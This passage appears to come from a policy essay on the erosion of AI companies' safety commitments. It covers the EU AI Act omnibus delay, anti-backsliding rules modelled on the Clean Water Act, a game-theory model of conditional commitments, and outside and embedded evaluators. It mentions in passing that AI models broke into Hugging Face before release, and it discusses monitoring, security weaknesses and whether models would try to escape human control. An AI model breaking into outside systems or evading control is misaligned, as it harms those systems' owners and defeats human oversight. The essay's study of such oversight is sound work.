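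PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament replaced the Commission's flexible dates with fixed ones to make the law more predictable. Under the Commission's version, the rules on hiring software could have started on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will, if standards had been ready on 1 December 2026. But fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, and they prevent the Commission from influencing the start date by judging whether the standards are good enough. Both versions would have required a new law for any delay beyond December 2027.

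Lawmakers used the reopening of the Act to add two bans as well as to weaken some duties. The delay did not satisfy people who wanted a looser law. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo had criticised the Act in the same way before the omnibus passed, so the delay did not create that demand, though opponents of the delay could cite Raposo's reaction as proof that one concession leads to demands for more.

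The treatment of machinery is more likely to prompt further requests. Once machine makers have their own regime, makers of medical devices can ask for one too. The regulation gives the Commission a limited way to respond. By August 2027, it must specify where companies can skip one of the Act's requirements because another EU law already protects people at least as well. Overall protection must not fall, and it would not be enough that a manufacturer finds the requirement expensive.

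### Eight months instead of overnight

The omnibus took 250 days from proposal to law. Parliament adopted its first position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and approved the final text on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, published their most important revisions on the day the changes took effect or after adopting them.

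The long procedure gave opponents time to object while the old rule still stood, and it changed the result. For example, the Commission proposed giving companies six extra months to mark AI-generated content, and the final law gives them four. The regulation's opening recitals also explain each weakening, including the softer duty on staff knowledge, whereas the companies in Zhu's study described most of their weakenings vaguely or not at all.

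But slowness also causes problems. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), only six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Until the votes in June, careful companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably disappear, while companies that bet on the delay saved money. A legislature is also slow when it needs to tighten a rule. To allow for this, the code's third draft recommended a fast procedure for emergency updates if AI threatened large-scale, irreversible harm.

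The delay does better on the five tests than most of the companies' changes. The lack of standards was a specific fact that anyone could check, and lawmakers could not have known in 2024 that the standards bodies would miss both deadlines. But that fact concerned feasibility, and the EU and its member states were partly responsible for it. Where a government was late in appointing a supervisor, the lack of one should not count for much in the delay's favor.

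The timing is reasonable, since the Commission made its proposal three months after the second missed deadline, and notice of the change was excellent. Symmetry is weaker, because the final law does not allow an earlier start if standards arrive early. However, lawmakers made the Act stricter in response to the spread of AI-generated sexual images, which suggests that new evidence could move them in either direction. The new bans are valuable, but they are a poor exchange for the later start because they do nothing for a job applicant whom biased software rejects in 2027.

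A delay was therefore justified for systems that needed a certificate nobody could issue, and a period without fines would have been justified for the others. Postponing every duty went further than the evidence required. Weakening the duty on staff knowledge was closer to erosion than the delay was. Lawmakers cited the burden on small firms, but they gave no evidence that staff already knew enough, and they could have exempted small firms without loosening the duty for large ones.

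## Rules that slow erosion and still allow revision

The EU's slow procedure gave opponents of its delay a chance to change the plan, a chance that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI did not get. Rules about how a commitment can change may therefore prevent some erosion even if the pressure on the company stays the same. No single rule works against every mechanism, and a rule strict enough to prevent every weakening would also prevent justified ones.

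| Mechanism | Rule that resists it | Case it might have changed | Revisions it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-change tolerance | Marked-up texts, comparison with the first version, notice before a change takes effect | Anthropic's wider exception of 2024, which its changelog omitted | Any that the company will defend in public |
| Vague terms | Outsiders judge whether a model has reached a threshold | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Changes to the threshold itself |
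| Competitor clauses | Mutual commitments that bind once rivals join | OpenAI's clause of 2025 | Any while rivals stay out |
| Attitude change | A stated reason and an expiry date for every exception | OpenAI's narrow reading of its rule on internal use | Exceptions that fresh evidence supports |
| Political power | Enforcement by bodies the company neither funds nor appoints | xAI's breach of its own limit on dishonesty | Any that the enforcer accepts |

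### Making changes visible and exceptions temporary

Tolerance for small changes depends on people not looking closely. A redline, a copy of a text with every deletion and insertion marked, makes changes much easier to see. It would have shown at once that Meta had deleted "match or" from its framework in 2025.

A redline against the previous version shows only the latest step. If a company cuts its testing hours by 10% in each of ten revisions, every redline shows a 10% cut, while the hours fall to about 35% of the original (0.9¹⁰). An additional redline against the original version would show the total cut.

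Anthropic comes fairly close to this, because the changelog in its policy goes back to 2023, but the entries are uneven. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains five changes made in July 2026 but gives the February rewrite only two sentences, one of which refers readers to a summary elsewhere. Someone who read only the log would learn that Anthropic had promised not to train models without adequate safeguards, but not that it had dropped the promise.

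Notice of a change is most useful before the change takes effect. California lets companies justify a change up to 30 days afterwards, but legislators could require the justification 30 days beforehand. The waiting period could apply only to changes that loosen a company's rules, so that a company could still tighten them the same day it discovers a new danger.

Expiry dates counter people's tendency to get used to an exception and start treating it as the rule. In February 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework seemed to require. If OpenAI had recorded this as a six-month exception, it would have had to justify it again in August, just after its models had broken into Hugging Face. An expiry date also means that supporters of an exception have to get it renewed, rather than opponents having to get it repealed.

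Renewals can become routine, however. A company could guard against this by requiring evidence gathered since the last renewal. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules has fixed end dates, but if the technical standards are still missing in 2027, lawmakers can cite that again to justify another delay.

### Who decides, and who pays them

Outside reviewers help when terms are vague because they have no launch date to meet. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Yet the policy's strictest promises apply only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold by July 2026, but its view had no effect under the policy.

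If the outside evaluator finds it plausible that a model has crossed a threshold and the company disagrees, a rule could require the stricter safeguards until they settle the matter. The company could still propose a better threshold, but it could not decide alone that its latest model falls below the current one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. Companies make few standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. It is far easier for an evaluator to check whether a six-week trial took place than whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. Outside judgement therefore works best if companies also write more concrete promises and publish the evidence behind them.

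A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and a company that pays its evaluator voluntarily can stop paying. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for a lenient one. Under the proposal, each large developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and the authorities could block risky models.

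Industry funding is less of a problem for an overseer if the industry cannot withhold it. New York's AI office gets its funding from the developers it oversees, but the law requires them to pay. An evaluator that depends on a contract with one company is in a weaker position, even if the contract is generous.

### A water permit that is hard to loosen

The US Clean Water Act contains a well-developed non-regression rule, which allows a standard to be loosened only on listed grounds. Factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge waste into rivers. Each permit sets limits on pollutants and lasts at most five years. In 1987 Congress added the anti-backsliding rule, which generally forbids a new permit from setting a looser limit than the old one.

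The U.S. Code (2018) lists the exceptions. The table pairs each of the main ones with a change it might allow if a similar rule covered AI commitments.

| Ground for a looser limit | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Substantial alterations to the plant | Dropping a test for a feature that the company has removed |
| Information that was not available when the permit was issued | Anthropic's longer testing interval, if its account of the old one is right |
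| A technical mistake or a misreading of the law | Anthropic's July 2026 correction for the case where research slows down |
| Events beyond the permit holder's control, with no reasonable remedy | The EU's delay for systems that needed a certificate nobody could issue |
| The holder installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not meet the limit | Lowering a security standard to the level a company has actually achieved |

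New information counts only if it would have justified a looser limit when the regulator issued the original permit. This rule closely resembles the timing test for a justified revision. OpenAI could not have used this ground to stop tracking persuasion, because it reported no new finding. Anthropic would have had trouble using it to drop the pause, since most of its reasons predated the promise or would have applied equally in 2024.

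The last ground would have been more useful to Anthropic, but only later, because a polluter has to install the equipment and run it properly before asking for relief. Anthropic moved its standard for security against states into its recommendations for the industry without first building such security and finding that it fell short. Even after an honest attempt, this ground may be too generous for AI, because a company cannot take back a stolen model, whereas a river can often recover from somewhat too much waste.

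The rule may also be too strict for AI because it does not count revised test methods as new information. This exclusion stops a polluter from escaping a limit by measuring differently, but tests of AI models are so immature that a better test may be the best reason to change a rule. OpenAI's discovery that repeating ability tests was a poor way to judge safeguards would have to qualify as a technical mistake instead.

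The Act also limits how far an exception can go. A looser permit must still follow current national guidelines and cannot cause a breach of the river's water quality standard. A similar minimum in a competitor clause would prevent one reckless company from lowering everyone else's safeguards to just above its own.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) describes permit limits that officials set by their own professional judgement because no national guideline existed. If the agency later issued a laxer guideline, the anti-backsliding rule generally prevented officials from loosening those permits to match it. AI companies may soon face a similar situation. Under a similar rule, a company that set a strict threshold before any industry standard existed could not adopt a weaker standard once there was one.

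### How the rule has worked

EPA notes in its guidance that the rule covers only limits and does not address permit conditions. An AI law with the same scope might protect a capability threshold but not a promise to test every three months.

Courts have had to decide what counts as a limit. LexBlog describes a case in which Northwest Environmental Advocates argued that Oregon's environmental regulator had illegally weakened a permit by deleting a provision. The court disagreed because the provision was an open-ended duty concerning the water that received the waste, and the enforceable limits on the discharge itself remained.

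Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause was also an open-ended duty. A court that reasoned the same way might have let Anthropic delete the promise. A non-regression rule for AI would have to list the supporting promises it protects, such as testing schedules and audits.

The legal article *Antibacksliding* advises permit holders to examine proposed limits closely before accepting them, because those limits may be impossible to relax later. It adds that water quality standards were becoming stricter anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much cleaner the anti-backsliding rule itself has made any river.

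The biggest difference is that a regulator writes the permit, while an AI company writes its own framework. The company could delete a non-regression rule one week and loosen its thresholds the next. It could make this harder by requiring the same listed grounds and the same notice for changing the rule as for loosening a threshold, but someone outside the company would still have to enforce that.

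A state could make this rule law by forbidding companies to loosen their published frameworks except on listed grounds. Companies would then have a reason to publish weaker frameworks initially. The minimum standards proposed in New York in May 2026 would limit this, because a company could not start below them.

### Voluntary promises with penalties

Non-regression rules keep a company from weakening its safety commitments, but they don't get its rivals to make the same ones. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when companies in a race would choose to make binding commitments.

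In the model, two companies compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs more and is slower. In the main example, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The first to finish takes the prize, and companies that finish together share it. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60%, and two safe companies each receive an average reward of 100 per unit of time. If we ignore the small costs and income along the way, each company's expected reward is as follows.

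| | The rival works safely | The rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| The company works safely | 100 | About 0 |
| The company works unsafely | 120 | 60 |

An unsafe company racing a safe one wins the whole prize, worth 200, and gets it 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only 40% of the time. Its expected payoff is 200 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 120. A company does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does, but if both work unsafely, each ends up with 60 instead of the 100 they would get by both working safely.

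For an unsafe speed of s, this conflict between individual and shared interests arises when the chance of disaster lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, the range is 33% to 78%. Above this range, companies tend to become safe without any rule. Below it, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones, so risk-taking is desirable in the model.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 companies that tend to copy the more successful ones and occasionally try something else. They let safe companies punish every unsafe rival by slowing it down. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed unsafe work at low levels of risk, where such work is beneficial in the model. A lot of unsafe work survived at risk levels where safety was better for everyone if punishment slowed both companies equally.

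They then let companies agree beforehand to work safely. A partner or an outside institution could punish a company only for breaking such an agreement. At low risk, most companies openly declined to commit. At the lower end of the conflict range, the most successful companies were those that committed, kept their word and punished partners that did not. At still higher risk, companies mostly worked safely without an agreement. Compared with punishment alone, the option to commit reduced unsafe work in the conflict range without suppressing it at low risk. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

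Agreements worked because the successful companies acted safely only with partners that had also committed. In the example, a company that refuses to commit therefore faces an unsafe rival and gets 60, and can no longer get 120 by exploiting a careful one. A company that commits and keeps its promise gets about 100.

AI companies could each promise to delay models that lack certain safeguards, on the condition that named rivals make the same promise. This would address Anthropic's main objection to its old pause commitment, which was that the company would have to act alone. Unlike a competitor clause, which only lets a company weaken its safeguards in response to rivals, this promise would require stronger safeguards once those rivals had committed.

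### What the model leaves out

In the model, everyone can see who has broken an agreement. Real companies can barely judge their rivals' safeguards, so they would need inspectors they all trust. Anthropic's existing promise to match careful rivals has this problem, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them.

Penalties also have to be severe. The strongest penalty in the simulations cuts a cheating company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe company. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's law, would hardly slow a leading AI developer. When punishment was inefficient, some companies in the simulations made promises and broke them. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as one solution.

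The model's most serious limitation is its assumption that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, risk-taking counts as good for the group even when the chance of disaster is 30%. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it is a pandemic that kills people who had no share in the prize. Including those losses would shrink the range in which risk-taking is desirable, and might eliminate it. The warning about over-regulation therefore does not apply to catastrophic risks, although the argument for conditional promises could.

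The model also includes only clear promises, whereas a real company can commit to "appropriate" safeguards, get credit for joining and carry on almost as before. The main results are for two companies, but Han and colleagues expect the same pattern with more companies, based on their earlier work.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested whether one company's promise can lead another to make the same one. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same. Amodei calls such effects a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies often then become interested in the practice.

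On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz was glad that it did this voluntarily, but thought the agreements gave assessors less access than employees have. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. So Anthropic's example apparently had some effect, but OpenAI faced no penalty for doing less than Altman had promised.

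### What Anthropic's own checks can stop

Anthropic has more internal checks than most companies. The most formal requires its board to approve any change to the policy "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore block a weakening, while the Trust can only advise against it. This check did not prevent the largest weakening, the removal of the pause commitment, which the board approved in February 2026.

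The board and the Trust have less say over ordinary decisions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve most Risk Reports themselves, then inform the two bodies. Both bodies have a veto when marginal risk plays a "major role", which is a useful obstacle, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major. The officer also interprets the policy, so board approval offers little protection against a narrow reading of a vague term. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's first policy doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

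The public record is a second check. Anthropic keeps old versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap online, and each Risk Report must discuss changes to the Roadmap's goals, any goals Anthropic missed, and notable cases where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described. The last requirement could reveal lapses that comparing policy texts would not. The record makes it harder for Anthropic to lower a goal silently, but it can still lower one openly, and it grades its own performance.

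Outside reviewers can publicly criticise a Risk Report, including the decision to redact parts of it. But Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board may act before it sees the review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first and may later require this. Requiring it would be a small change, but it would give the board an independent opinion while it could still refuse approval.

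### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are the newest check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some of the worst problems. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened well before release. Embedded evaluators can also see whether the company's monitoring covers all uses of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

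There is some evidence that such access helps. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both companies then had the chance to fix problems that comparing their published frameworks could not have revealed.

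Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence, as it did from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Readers could therefore tell how much they had to take on trust, though they could not check the missing evidence.

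Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet accountants' standards of independence.

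METR's later work answers part of this. In November it publicly criticised how Anthropic had described its own acceleration, which a captive evaluator would probably have avoided. It had also secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can probably afford more staff. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it cannot halt a training run, and Anthropic decides whether METR stays.

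Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude people with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has less reason than a charity to publish findings that would make its clients hesitate to use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators have no agreed standards for access and reporting, and no settled source of funding.

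A law could make embedded evaluators a stronger check without changing their daily work. Amodei includes them among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the overall pace of progress. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and could act on their warnings, a company could no longer end an awkward inspection by withdrawing its invitation.

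### When a promise is too rigid to make

All these rules make commitments harder to weaken, which may discourage companies from making them. Volokh's concept of slippery slope inefficiency helps explain why. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* gives the example of a gun register that most voters would support on its own. Some of them vote against it because they fear it will lead to confiscation, so it fails.

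Volokh suggests a constitutional right to own guns that still permits modest restrictions. That right would make confiscation unlikely, so voters who feared it could accept a gun register.

AI companies face the same problem in reverse. A company may support a strict promise but fear that it will be stuck with it if the promise turns out to be mistaken. Suppose it is considering a permanent promise to run a six-week trial before certain releases. There is a 70% chance that the promise is sound, in which case it is worth 4 on some scale. There is a 30% chance that it is mistaken, and keeping it anyway would cost 10. The expected value is

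0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2

The company doesn't make the promise, even though it is probably sound. Now add an exception that lets the company drop the trial if new evidence shows it to be mistaken. The company still loses something while it gathers the evidence and waits for approval, but the loss falls from 10 to 3:

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9

The exception gives the company a reason to make the promise. The company now needs to be only 43% sure that the promise is sound, whereas it would otherwise need to be more than 71% sure.

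The company can also misuse an exception. Suppose it sometimes invokes the exception when the promise is sound, and the promise is then worth nothing. In this example, the promise would still be worth making unless the company did this in more than about 68% of the cases where the promise is sound. This favours a promise with an imperfect exception over no promise, but it leaves out the harm to people who relied on the promise and took no precautions of their own. If that harm is large, a promise with a loose exception can be worse than none, as the purists in the hypothetical vote on a pause rule believed.

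The wording of the exception therefore matters more than whether there is one. An exception for new evidence, confirmed by an outside body, would have let Anthropic replace its quarterly tests but probably would not have let OpenAI drop persuasion from its tracked risk categories. An exception for any change the company considers appropriate would have allowed both.

Volokh also suggests a presumption against even small changes in areas where slippery slopes are likely, though people could set it aside when a change has great benefits. A non-regression rule turns this into a procedure by requiring whoever wants a change to prove the case for it. Another suggestion is to make changes as part of a compromise in which each side gains something, so that neither looks like the clear winner. For a safety framework, this could mean letting a company relax a testing schedule only if it strengthens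 another safeguard against the same risk.

However, entrenching a rule can also start a slippery slope. Volokh warns that a constitutional right may change attitudes and lead judges or voters to extend it further than its supporters intended. An entrenched AI threshold could similarly gain prestige and stay in place after it no longer reflected the danger. California's law partly guards against this by requiring a yearly review of definitions.
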